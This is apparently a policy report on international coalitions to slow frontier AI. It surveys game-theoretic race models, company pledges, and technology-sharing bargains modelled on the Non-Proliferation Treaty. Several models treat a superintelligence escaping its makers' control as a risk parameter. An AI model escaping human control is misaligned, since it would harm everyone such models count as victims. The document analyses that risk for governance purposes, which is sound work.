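A small minority of employees signed, but they included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, was absent. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement as companies, and Altman said OpenAI had helped with its wording.

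On 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers should immediately slow the improvement of AI capabilities because investing in safety alone was no longer enough. Amodei blamed commercial incentives for a race to the bottom, promised to give outside evaluators access to Anthropic's internal work, and asked the government for an antitrust waiver so that competitors could coordinate on safety. Without a waiver, companies that agreed to hold back products could face charges of illegal collusion.

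Altman said OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment, and Elon Musk also agreed. But Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a conference that developers should "run as fast as you can". Trump said some guardrails were possible, then complained of "negative forces" warning about things that he said would not happen. A letter released that month by the New York State Assembly (2026) urged the companies to agree among themselves on a way of pacing AI that outsiders could verify, without waiting for governments. At the end of September, companies signed a set of voluntary commitments with Trump called the White House Accord (see "Whether governments will join").

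### Whether the companies are protecting themselves

Anthropic would benefit from some kinds of slowdown. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that the company was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei made the proposal. Rules that froze the companies' positions would preserve Anthropic's lead, and expensive safety requirements could keep out smaller competitors.

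Some also suspect that frightening warnings serve as advertising, since calling a product dangerously powerful also promotes it as powerful. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted both accusations in June, when Amodei proposed letting the government block risky systems. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that Anthropic's call that month was not genuine and that Amodei probably wanted to continue at full speed.

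The July statement does little to resolve these doubts, because signing a request for new tools requires almost no sacrifice from a company. Pausing training and admitting outside evaluators are more convincing because they require a real sacrifice, although OpenAI paused only after an embarrassing security failure. The terms of a slowdown would be more informative than anyone's motives. A licensing system that made it harder to start an AI company would protect Anthropic and OpenAI, whereas a limit on the most capable models would restrict them before anyone else.

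Anthropic does not want a slowdown that lets China take the lead. Its paper about American and Chinese AI in 2028 argues that democracies must stay ahead. Amodei's September essay also describes a Chinese lead as a grave danger. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) calls that claim "more asserted than demonstrated". With these views, Anthropic can support limits on itself and its American competitors, but it will want China to accept limits too.

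### What a coalition could do

One possibility is that states drive the companies. Fear of a rival would lead governments to fund AI projects or order companies to speed up, as the 2024 commission wanted. A coalition could then address that fear directly. Once each government had good evidence that the other was holding back, it could stop funding faster development, and companies that depended on its money would slow down.

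Companies may drive states rather than the reverse, competing for customers and investors and citing China to persuade governments not to interfere. In that case, ending the rivalry between governments would leave the competition between companies in place, and each country would have to regulate its own companies. A coalition could still help by removing the argument that regulation would let China win. It could also set common rules, so that companies couldn't avoid them by moving to another member country. But companies that used China only as an excuse would look for another reason to oppose the rules.

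Competition between companies and rivalry between states can also reinforce each other. Companies encourage a government to fear its rival, and the government responds by leaving them unregulated. Their rapid progress then looks to the rival like a national campaign, which gives the companies new evidence of a race. The record up to late 2026 fits this account best. Competition between American companies seems to account for most of the speed, while rivalry with China discourages the US government from limiting it.

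A government may need a foreign agreement before it restrains its own companies. Imagine that three American companies each release two new generations of AI a year, and that Congress considers a law allowing only one. No company would lose ground to the other two, so all three might support the law. But a Chinese competitor that kept releasing two generations a year would gain one generation on them every year. Congress might therefore reject the law unless China agreed to an equal limit. Such an agreement would slow the American companies indirectly, by making the law politically possible.

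Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI and signed the July statement, thinks an agreement between the United States and China would be enough to start with. It would need to cover private development as well as government programmes to have much effect, and require each country to inspect its companies and enforce the limits on them. If the two governments only promised not to start their own Manhattan Projects, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would have as much reason to hurry as before.

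## Whether a coalition changes a state's best choice

An agreement slows AI only if the governments that sign it would rather keep it than break it. Researchers have built mathematical models of this choice since at least 2013. Most treat each state as a single player that sets the pace for all its companies, which leaves out competition between companies within a state. The state's best choice then depends on a handful of quantities, such as how much the loser of the race gets and how bad a catastrophe would be, and a coalition can change some of them.

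### What makes competitors cut corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, report 2013, journal version 2016) presents a model that many later ones extend. In it, several teams race to build the first AI. Each team has a random level of capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI fails, every team suffers a disaster.

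For example, a team with capability 0.9 and safety 0.6 scores 0.3. A weaker team with capability 0.7 can beat it by cutting its safety to 0.3, which gives a score of 0.4. But the weaker team's AI then has a 70% chance of causing a disaster.

A successful AI is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, each loser gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At an enmity of 0, the teams do not mind who wins. At 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. If no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself, the probability of disaster with n teams is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. With μ = 1, this gives:

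| | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| **Two teams** | 50% | 0% |
| **Five teams** | 80% | 60% |

A coalition could reduce the number of teams by merging national projects, and it could make a rival's victory less frightening through shared benefits or security guarantees. Armstrong and colleagues recommend much the same. They see less hope of raising μ, which measures how much ability counts compared with risk-taking, because it depends mainly on the technology.

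An important limit of the model is that the worst possible payoff is 0, so at full enmity a team considers a disaster that kills everyone no worse than losing. Fear of catastrophe therefore cannot outweigh fear of defeat. In later models it can, and some of them lead to much more hopeful conclusions.

### What rivals know about each other

In the same model, knowing more about capabilities can raise the risk of disaster. With two teams, μ = 1 and full enmity, the risk rises from 50% to 67% if each team learns its own capability, because a team that knows it is weak has more reason to cut safety. The risk is also 67% if each team knows both capabilities, because two teams that find they are close will cut safety to get ahead. At an enmity of 0.5, the risk is 56% when each team knows only its own capability and 42% when each knows both.

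This could be a problem for coalitions that rely on openness, as Plan A does. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) examines the question in a race between two states. In the earlier model the state with the highest score always wins, but research involves luck, so this paper's model gives the weaker state a chance too. Decisiveness measures how much a lead matters. A state whose score is 0.5 higher wins 62% of the time at a decisiveness of 1 and 95% at a decisiveness of 6.

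Publishing both states' capabilities can make the race safer or more dangerous. If the states discover that they are far apart, the leader can be careful with little risk of being overtaken, and the laggard gains little by rushing. If they discover that they are close, they may sacrifice safety to win. In the main numerical example, with an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge is safer up to a decisiveness of about 6 and more dangerous above that.

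Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate these effects with Cold War cases. In the late 1950s, Soviet leaders boasted about their missile production without proving it. The US Air Force believed it was far behind, and the United States built missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and learned that the Soviet Union had only four. In the space race, by contrast, the Soviet Union publicly demonstrated its abilities by launching Sputnik, and the United States hurried to launch its own satellite within four months. South Africa kept its nuclear weapons secret and set off no race. The cases fit the theory, but they are a weak test because nobody can measure how decisive those races were.

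Openness about capabilities is most dangerous when a race is close and highly decisive, and a race to superintelligence could be both. But states in this model can race harder in response to what they learn, whereas a coalition would combine openness with limits on what each state may do. Its inspectors would look mainly for violations. The danger would be greatest if the limits collapsed and two states knew they were almost level.

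Another of the paper's results supports rules that cover everyone. If the loser's tests can also cause a disaster, both states spend less on safety, because each controls only part of the risk. An agreement that restrained only the leader would not solve this problem.

### How the loser's payoff changes the choice

The two AI games in the opening section used numbers chosen to fit RAND's model. The model's general form shows how much a coalition has to change. The state that reaches AGI first gets A, and the other gets B. As before, if both make the same choice, each is equally likely to come first. Both lose c if either races. If only one races, the other still comes first with probability x, which is less than a half.

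Suppose the other state is holding back. Racing then raises a state's chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x, and coming first is worth A − B more than coming second. The state gains from racing if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

When this holds, the states are in a prisoner's dilemma. When c is larger, they are in a coordination game, and mutual restraint becomes stable.

Suppose x = 0.3, A = 100, B = 20 and c = 10. The prize for coming first, A − B, is then 80. Racing alone raises a state's chance of winning it by 20 percentage points, which is worth 16. This exceeds the cost of 10, so both states race. If B rises to 60, the prize falls to 40 and the gain from racing falls to 8. This is less than the cost, so a state does better to hold back as long as its rival does. The table shows one state's payoffs.

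| | Hold back, B = 20 | Race, B = 20 | Hold back, B = 60 | Race, B = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rival holds back** | 60 | 66 | 80 | 78 |
| **Rival races** | 34 | 50 | 62 | 70 |

The winner could also bring the gap to 40 without any new wealth by giving the loser 20 of its own. A would then fall to 80 and B would rise to 40. The section "Whether sharing technology and benefits can pay for restraint" covers how states might arrange such a transfer.

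A coalition could also reduce the advantage of racing alone. If its control of chips cut a lone racer's chance of winning from 70% to 60%, the gain would again be 8, even with B at 20. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) assesses an agreement's stability by how much the first state to break it improves its chance of winning. By that test, an agreement that only monitors chips may be weak, because a state can suddenly use all of them to race.

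Mutual racing stays stable whatever the coalition does to these three quantities, unless it also punishes racers. Once the rival races, both states suffer the loss c anyway, so a state that joins in gets the gain from racing without any further loss. A state should therefore hold back only if it is confident enough that its rival will too. RAND's payoffs imply that it must see the chance of this as at least the gain from racing divided by c. With B = 60, that is 8/10, or 80%. Raising B to 80 lowers it to 40%. If B stays at 60 but both governments come to see the danger as four times as great, it falls to 20%. More generous sharing and greater fear of catastrophe both reduce the trust a coalition needs.

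Abraham and colleagues also let the states choose repeatedly until AGI arrives. If one state cheats and AGI does not arrive in that round, both states race from then on. With the original payoffs (B = 20), and ignoring any profit from weaker AI along the way, keeping the agreement is worth 60. Cheating is worth 66 if AGI arrives in that round and 50 if it does not, so cheating is the better choice when the chance of arrival is above 62.5%. At a 20% chance, cheating is worth 53.2 on average and the agreement holds, while at 80% it is worth 62.8 and the agreement fails.

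So states can still hold back even in a prisoner's dilemma, provided that they discover cheating in time and AGI is not about to arrive. This is a strong reason to start a coalition early. The model is slightly too favorable to agreements, though, because it assumes that racing never makes AGI arrive sooner. It also assumes that AGI arrives eventually even if both states hold back, and that careful development carries none of the extra danger of racing, so it describes a slowdown better than a halt.

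### When a careful state can still win

In RAND's model, a state that holds back while its rival races does nothing to prevent a catastrophe. Roussel and colleagues assume that holding back helps prevent one. In their model, each of two states either races or pauses. If a state races and wins, its superintelligence has a 15% chance of escaping control. Pausing removes that risk but makes the state less likely to win. They call pausing a moratorium, but a state that pauses can still build superintelligence first, and everyone is safe if it does.

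A safe win is worth 1, and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. Losing control is worth −C. At C = 1, a catastrophe is as far below zero as a safe win is above it. Two more quantities matter. One is s, the probability that a racing state's system stays under control, here 0.85. The other is σ, the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. If L is a state's chance of losing when both make the same choice, it pauses alongside a rival that pauses if

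C ≥ [W/(1 − s)] × [1 − exp(−(1 − s)/σ)] × L − 1,

and it pauses even if the rival races when

C ≥ [sW/(1 − s)] × [exp((1 − s)/σ) − 1] × L − 1.

For two equally capable states, with σ = 0.2, the thresholds are:

| Winner's advantage | Pauses if its rival pauses | Pauses whatever its rival does |
|---|---|---|
| **W = 1** | C of at least 0.76 | C of at least 2.16 |
| **W = 0.5** | C of at least −0.12 | C of at least 0.58 |

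Suppose C is 0.5. When the winner takes everything, a state gets 0.526 by racing alone and 0.500 if both pause, so both race. When the winner's advantage is half as large, a state gets 0.687 by racing alone and 0.750 if both pause. Mutual racing is still stable, but only barely, because a state whose rival races gets 0.563 by racing and 0.559 by pausing. The states are now in a coordination game rather than a certain race, and each should pause if it sees at least a 6% chance that its rival will. Coordination games differ in how much assurance a coalition must provide. In RAND's example with B = 60, which is also a coordination game, a state needs to be 80% confident that its rival will pause.

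Roussel and colleagues divide the possibilities into four "worlds":

| World | What is stable |
|---|---|
| **Preemption** | Both states race |
| **Trust** | Both pause, or both race |
| **Safe Harmony** | Both pause |
| **Subversion** | The leader pauses and the laggard races |

Subversion can arise when one state is ahead. Suppose the leader would win 73% of the time if both made the same choice, and that W and C are both 1. The leader pauses because a catastrophe would ruin its good chance of winning. The laggard would probably lose if both were careful, so it takes the risk of moving fast. If W falls to 0.5, losing is less bad and the laggard also prefers to pause, which makes a mutual pause the only stable outcome.

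This example suggests that a coalition should care most about what it offers the laggard. Aschenbrenner expects a leader to use its lead for safety and make the laggard an offer only afterward, which would give the laggard a strong reason to gamble in the meantime. *Safety Not Guaranteed* reaches a more optimistic conclusion about laggards. In the model of risky technology races it analyses, a laggard that is weak, or only moderately hostile to the leader, does not use a risky technology until it has caught up.

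The thresholds also depend heavily on σ. If σ falls from 0.2 to 0.1, two equal states with W = 1 pause together only once C reaches 1.59, and unconditionally only once it reaches 8.86. Governments that know what it takes to build superintelligence, and can see that speed will decide who wins, are much harder to restrain. If AI progress becomes more predictable, a coalition may have to offer more to get the same result.

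Roussel and colleagues think that governments' estimates of C are rising. They cite expert warnings, opinion polls and the creation of government AI safety institutes. These are signs that people worry more about AI, but they do not measure how a government would weigh a catastrophe against defeat by a rival. Nobody knows whether American and Chinese leaders would put C at 0.5 or at 5, and a state's best choice in the model is very different at those two values.

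### When catastrophe drops out of the decision

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, comes to a much darker conclusion, in which fear of catastrophe does not slow the race at all. Two states are near the end of the race and must decide when to deploy AGI. The first to do so pays a cost, I. The AGI works as intended with probability π, which rises with the time spent on safety research, and then produces a value of V. The follower gets a share, S, of that value. If the AGI fails, both states suffer damage D. Their expected payoffs are:

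- Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected damage, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so it does not affect which is larger. A state prefers to lead whenever (1 − 2S)πV exceeds I, however large D is.

Let π = 0.6, I = 10, D = 100 and V = 50. If the follower's share is 0.2, the payoff is −26 for leading and −34 for following. Both states expect to be worse off than if AGI did not exist, yet each would rather go first. Raising the damage D to 1,000 changes the payoffs to −386 and −394, so leading is still better by 8. Tan calls this the "suicide region", where states deploy a system although they expect it to harm them. A larger D widens the region because it makes more deployments harmful without weakening the incentive to go first.

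Sharing the prize does change the decision. In this example, waiting becomes the better choice once the follower's share exceeds one third. At a share of 0.4, leading is worth −32 and following is worth −28. A penalty that falls only on the leader can have the same effect. Tan proposes that a developer deposit a large sum before deployment and lose it if it deploys without an independent safety certificate. At a share of 0.2, an expected penalty of more than 8 would be enough to make waiting the better choice.

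The size of the catastrophe matters again if each state thinks it is more careful than its rival. Suppose a state believes its own AGI has a 60% chance of working safely and its rival's has only 50%. With D = 100, deploying first then seems to reduce the expected loss by 10. A state that fears catastrophe more therefore has a stronger reason to deploy first. Tan calls this the "saviour premium" and finds the same reasoning in public statements by several heads of AI companies. A coalition with common safety standards could reduce the premium by giving each state less reason to think the other reckless.

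Tan expects monitoring to help at first, because a state that knows its rival is far from AGI can take its time. Near the end of the race, however, a state that is behind may learn from monitoring that it is about to lose, and might then rush to deploy an unsafe system. Tan would therefore combine monitoring with a shared prize.

### Why the models give different answers

The models' answers depend on what happens to a state that holds back.

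| Model | If one state holds back | Does fear of catastrophe encourage restraint? |
|---|---|---|
| **Abraham and colleagues** | Its rival's choice determines whether both pay the cost of haste | Yes, if the rival is likely to hold back |
| **Roussel and colleagues** | It may still win, and then everyone is safe | Yes, even if the rival races |
| **Tan** | Its rival deploys a system that is just as dangerous | No |

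Tan argues that the RAND model describes states before a race begins, whereas in Tan's model the rival is already racing. This explains much of the difference. In both models, c doesn't affect the choice of a state whose rival races. Tan in effect studies only that case, since the follower's payoff assumes that somebody deploys. If both states could wait, they could avoid payoffs of −26 or −34, and π would rise in the meantime.

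A coalition tries to give states the opportunity to wait together. Suppose both states agree to build nothing, which leaves each with a payoff of 0, and a state that breaks the agreement either wins or causes a catastrophe. If the catastrophe is nine times as bad as victory is good, breaking the agreement makes sense only if the chance of catastrophe is below 10%. In this case, the size of the catastrophe matters a great deal. But the calculation assumes that the other state is keeping its promise.

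The models also differ on the effect of a "warning shot", a serious AI accident that falls short of ending civilisation. Roussel and colleagues' thresholds imply that a warning shot could move governments from racing to pausing if it persuaded them to take loss of control more seriously. Tan predicts that it would do little unless governments used it to change the payoffs, and that it might even speed up a state that blamed the accident on its rival's carelessness. An accident would therefore be more likely to produce restraint if a coalition already had inspections and shared benefits ready to offer.

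#### Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that people who want to race have misunderstood the strategic situation. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would let its owner defeat any other state, even one with nuclear weapons. If so, rivals have a strong reason to attack the project before it is finished. A system that powerful would also be extremely dangerous if its makers lost control of it, and it would probably have to improve too fast for methods of control to keep up. Finally, the few people in charge of it could dominate their own country, so a democracy that won the race might not remain a democracy.

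If each state sees these dangers, it prefers mutual restraint to racing alone. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, another name for the coordination game. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will. They conclude that inspections could be far from perfect and still work, and that the agreement might need little enforcement.

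They also show how a frightened state could decide to race anyway. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 90% chance of controlling superintelligence if it builds it, and that there is a 20% chance China will build it if the United States does not. Suppose it also regards a Chinese project as equivalent to destruction. Building therefore carries a 10% risk of disaster and waiting carries a 20% risk, so the United States builds. To make waiting the safer choice, a coalition would have to reduce the chance of a Chinese project from 20% to below 10%, but not to zero.

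Other writers defend the prisoner's dilemma as a model of the AI race. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) assumes that governments care more about staying ahead of their rivals than about absolute safety, because defeat is a more immediate danger than misalignment. Under that assumption, a state that pauses becomes less secure if its rival continues, and both reduce safety work to the minimum. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) likewise concludes that, under certain conditions, the only stable outcome is for everyone to accelerate. It argues that agreements are hard to enforce because states can train AI in secret and no world authority can punish them. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts with a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China sabotage each other, but finds that adding a growing risk of catastrophe could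 create conditions for cooperation.

These arguments differ mainly in what they assume governments want. Katzke and Futerman assume that states put survival first, which makes winning a dangerous race unattractive. But a government that wants dominance for its own sake, or thinks the risk of losing control is tiny, does face a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman's argument is strongest against people such as Aschenbrenner, who believe that superintelligence would be overwhelmingly powerful and hard to control. It is weaker against officials who expect AI to bring a large but gradual advantage.

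Even then, a coalition might change the payoffs, as raising B does in RAND's example. Those who say that no agreement could work because the race is a prisoner's dilemma therefore need to show that nobody could change the payoffs enough.

### What two players with known payoffs leave out

These calculations assume that each state knows what it would get if it lost, but that depends on what the winner chooses to do with its power. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models this as a signalling problem. The leading state knows whether it would violate its rival's sovereignty after winning, but the rival does not, so the leader tries to show in advance that it would refrain.

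RAND's example indicates how credible a promise must be. Suppose the leader promises the loser 60, but the loser will get only 20 if the leader breaks its word. Restraint becomes stable when the loser expects more than 50 on average. The state that might lose must therefore think there is more than a 75% chance that the leader will keep its promise.

Most of the models also leave out changes that occur during an agreement. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose between pausing and racing while the level of capability that people can handle safely rises steadily. Evenly matched firms pause together if they are slightly beyond that level, but race if they are far beyond it. Faster safety progress and greater danger both favour pausing. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes similar findings by Fudenberg and Koh, who add that restraint is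 harder to sustain when firms can hide their capabilities.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) studies a pause between two states that might cheat in secret. At the start, the laggard would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped, so the leader has time to discover cheating and respond. But both states keep acquiring chips during the pause, and after 24 months the laggard could catch up in less than six. The less time there is to respond, the more monitoring the states need, and eventually the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to them. In Gan's main example, this happens after 18.9 months. If the states also carry out matching, verified safety research, the agreement can last 25.5 months. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement can last 31.8 months, but if monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement never works.

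The numbers are illustrative, and Gan takes several of them from the AI Futures Project's own scenario. Still, they are a challenge for Plan A, whose pause is supposed to last five years. A coalition could gain time by limiting the growth of computing power as well as its use, because that growth shortens the time to respond.

Finally, a coalition usually has more than two members. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026) describes a stricter test that economists use for environmental treaties. An agreement is stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. Here, members act for their joint benefit and each outsider acts for its own.

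Suppose ten equal states form a coalition to hold back on AI. Each state that holds back loses 2.5 but makes all ten safer by 1, so if all ten do it, each gets 7.5. A state that left while the other nine continued would get 9, because it would avoid the loss of 2.5 and give up only 1 in safety. Members therefore keep leaving until three remain. If one of those three left, holding back would no longer be worthwhile for the other two, so the three stay and get 0.5 each. The seven states outside the coalition get 3 each without holding back.

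Now suppose members also receive a benefit worth 2 that outsiders cannot have, such as access to advanced chips. Each member of the full coalition then gets 9.5, more than the 9 it would get by leaving, so all ten stay.

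## Whether sharing technology and benefits can pay for restraint

A benefit that only members receive can hold a coalition together, as long as they expect to keep receiving it. The leading state has the most to offer, but a rival that has stopped racing may have no way to make the leader keep its word. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, suggest that the leader share other technologies, instead of money, with a laggard that gives up one dangerous technology.

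### How the bargain works

In Stafford and Trager's model, two states add to their knowledge of AI one discovery at a time, and one state starts ahead. Each round, both decide whether to do research. Research lowers a state's payoff by 1, may produce a discovery, and may cause an accident that harms both states. Any discovery could turn out to be transformative AI, a breakthrough that changes the balance of power. In every round after that, the state that got there first earns a reward and the other takes a loss. Ordinary discoveries are valuable too. The states split the benefit of discoveries they both have, while the leader keeps the whole benefit of those only it has.

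Under the bargain, the laggard does no research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one older discovery, so a gap of two discoveries stays at two. The leader does not have to share the final breakthrough. If either side breaks these rules, the deal ends for good and each state is free to race.

The leader gains because nobody can overtake it, and the laggard gets a steady supply of tested technology without paying for research. Both also suffer half as many accidents as they would if both did research. In one numerical example, this cuts each state's expected loss from 0.5 to 0.25 per round.

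However, the leader keeps researching at the same speed under this bargain, so transformative AI arrives almost as soon as it would in a race. Alignment research gets more time only if the leader, no longer afraid of losing, decides to be more careful. Stafford and Trager expect the leader to feel less pressure to cut corners, but their model doesn't include spending on safety.

### Why money is harder to promise

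A single large payment would not work, because the laggard could take the money and resume racing. Regular payments would also fail if the leader shared no technology. Suppose the laggard would consider the race hopeless if it fell six discoveries behind. The gap widens with each discovery the leader makes, and once it reaches six, the leader can stop paying without risk. At five, the laggard knows the next discovery will end the payments, so it prefers to race while it still has a chance. The leader expects this and refuses to pay at five. That gives the laggard the same reason to race at four, and so on back to the beginning.

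Sharing technology avoids this because the gap stays the same and the laggard can always threaten to race again. Stafford and Trager find that this advantage matters most when ordinary discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is far off. When discoveries are rare, payments would last long enough to satisfy the laggard, and in some cases they work even though sharing technology does not.

Payments stop being a credible reward in this model because the leader keeps advancing. In a coalition where both states hold back, the gap between them need not widen, so payments could remain credible for as long as the limits on the leader stayed in place.

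### Why the gap matters

In Stafford and Trager's main example, the leader and the laggard can strike a bargain only when the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind. If the laggard is one behind, it refuses because it has a good chance of overtaking. If it is three or more behind, the leader refuses because it will probably win anyway and would rather keep its discoveries to itself.

Other assumptions give different results. If accidents are harmful enough, the leader will pay even a distant laggard to stop causing them. If ordinary AI is worth little, a distant laggard gives up without being offered anything. But if ordinary AI is extremely valuable, a deal fails whatever the gap between the two states, because both gain too much from breaking it. AI is a far bigger business than it was in 2022, which may have made a bargain harder, although research has also become more expensive.

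High stakes can help the two sides reach a deal. In the main example, losing the race lowers a side's payoff by 4 per round. If it lowered the payoff by only 1, the laggard would accept the deal at any gap, but the leader would refuse at every gap because it would have too little to fear. In other models, reducing the winner's advantage makes restraint easier. Here, it makes the laggard easier to satisfy but can also make the leader less willing to share.

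Nobody can say whether the real gap is the right size. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* puts the best Chinese systems several months or more behind American ones, but the model measures the gap in discoveries, and months can't be converted into those. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* recommends extending the American lead, partly to increase US leverage over China. A longer lead might make China more willing to accept a bargain and the United States less willing to offer one. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that Chinese leaders probably think time is on their side, which gives them little reason to sign, and that Americans may feel safe enough in the lead to carry on.

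The bargain can survive some secrecy. A laggard that did research in secret could not make much use of the results without revealing them, and an accident might expose the research. Cheating is therefore often not worthwhile when transformative AI is far away. If the laggard cannot see what the leader has discovered, the leader can hand over technology on a fixed schedule. But a leader that has made no recent discoveries might have nothing new to deliver, and the laggard could mistake bad luck for cheating.

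### The nuclear precedent

Stafford and Trager compare their bargain with the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that the treaty should ban the transfer of nuclear weapons technology to states without it. Many of those states objected to a permanent division between nuclear and non-nuclear states. American intelligence had estimated in 1958 that several of them could build a bomb within a decade, so the superpowers needed their signatures.

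The superpowers began revising the draft Non-Proliferation Treaty in late 1967. In the final text, the parties promised to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses of nuclear energy. States without nuclear weapons had to accept inspections, but the inspections were not to hinder their economic development. The nuclear powers also promised to disarm eventually, without setting a date.

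Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the five recognised nuclear powers have kept their promise to share civil nuclear technology much better than their promise to disarm. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which carries out the treaty's inspections, also helps members run reactors safely and protect nuclear fuel from theft. But more than half a century after the treaty took effect, all five powers still have their weapons.

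India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and all three built nuclear weapons. North Korea joined in 1985. In 1994 it agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in return for two power reactors and fuel oil. The reactors were years behind schedule when the deal collapsed in 2002 over American accusations that the country was secretly enriching uranium. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

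Sharing civil technology can give recipients the means to race, as it did with India. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Most major suppliers then began to require recipients to join non-proliferation agreements, which persuaded more states to sign. In 2008 the supplier countries made an exception for India, which gained access to civil nuclear trade without giving up its weapons.

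About 40 states could build nuclear weapons and only nine have done so, but how much of this restraint came from the exchange of technology is unclear. Stafford and Trager cite studies in which states that received civil nuclear help were more likely to seek weapons. One of the studies also found that treaty members were less likely to start a weapons programme, though states that didn't want the bomb may have been more willing to sign. American and Soviet protection of allies also contributed to this restraint.

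Stafford and Trager think civil assistance helped persuade Ukraine to give up the Soviet warheads on its territory in the 1990s. Russia promised in 1994 to respect Ukraine's borders, then seized Crimea in 2014. Once a state gives up its leverage, others may stop keeping their promises to it. Sharing technology is meant to solve this problem.

An AI bargain would require more of the country that is behind than the nuclear treaty did. The five nuclear powers already had their weapons, and other states were used to that. Under Stafford and Trager's bargain, China would have to let the United States reach transformative AI first and trust the US afterward. Civil and military uses are also harder to separate for AI than for nuclear technology. Inspectors can check that a power station's uranium is too weakly enriched for a bomb, but an AI system that can run a drug laboratory may also be able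 to do AI research.

### Pooling research instead

In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) propose that the two countries reach advanced AI together. They think disarmament is a poor fit for AI because states that gave up powerful models would lose cures and wealth as well as weapons. A model is computer code, so the leading country could give its rival a copy at almost no cost, but it might secretly keep a better version.

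They propose merging a leading American laboratory with a leading Chinese one, for example OpenAI and DeepSeek, and making the merged laboratory the best in the world. Both governments would direct their AI investment into it. The laboratory would train one base model and adapt it into an American and a Chinese version. Each country would also get roughly half of the computing power for running the models, since a model is of little use to a state that can run only a few copies.

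Secret cheating would be less attractive, because a country that cheated would have to outdo a joint laboratory with the best researchers and the most chips. But concentrating talent and money there could speed up AI unless the governments also agreed on limits. If the partnership ended, each country would leave with the researchers, methods and models it needed to race. Dividing computing power equally would also take away most of the United States' advantage in chips.

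#### The matchmaker proposal

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) proposes that competing AI laboratories cooperate while remaining separate. A regulator would arrange deals in which two laboratories pool chips, data and designs. It would also charge a Pigouvian tax, a fee equal to the harm an activity does to other people, and spend the money on alignment research. No government would have to force anyone to take part.

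Suppose two laboratories are each worth 100, and pooling resources would raise the value of each by 10. If finding the right assets to share, writing a contract and checking on each other would cost them 30 in total, they will not pool resources. A regulator that does this work cheaply and charges them a combined fee of 12 leaves each 4 better off. They might later try to avoid the fee by dealing directly, so the regulator would exclude anyone it caught from future deals.

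Each deal speeds up the race, so the fee has to fund enough alignment research to offset the added danger. In Tan's model of the race, which Kapelko extends, faster alignment research eventually stops states from deploying AI that they expect to harm them. But alignment research can also make AI more capable. Kapelko shows that if too much of the funded research has this effect, it never offsets the danger, however many deals the regulator arranges. The regulator would therefore have to measure each project's effect on capability before funding it.

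Another difficulty is that the fee rises with the size of the possible catastrophe, while the gain from pooling does not. In the example, if a deal added more than 20 to the expected damage, the fee would have to exceed the laboratories' combined gain. They would refuse the deal, and the race would continue without any new money for alignment. The scheme therefore works best when the danger is moderate. It also does nothing to slow the laboratories directly, so it would be a poor substitute for limits agreed between states.

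### Who would gain from Plan A

Plan A offers China major concessions, including access to American algorithms and time for its companies to catch up. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that these concessions are the most likely to make the deal unacceptable in Washington. But a deal that preserved a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment. Inspections can't solve this problem, because they show only whether each side is keeping to the terms, and a government may object to the terms themselves.

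American opposition is easy to find. Anthropic wants democracies "not to make it easier for the CCP [Chinese Communist Party] to catch up". Planned Obsolescence, whose author works on AI transparency and likes Plan A's version, acknowledges that under that plan the United States would lose "a huge chunk of its geopolitical lead". It expects a more limited system based on outside auditors.

Kokotajlo's reply to 80,000 Hours was that the United States would give up its lead in algorithms but keep its lead in compute. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* gives the figures behind this:

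| Share of the world's AI compute | Before the deal | In 2040 under Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| **United States** | 80% | 35% |
| **China** | 8% | 20% |
| **Other countries** | 12% | 45% |

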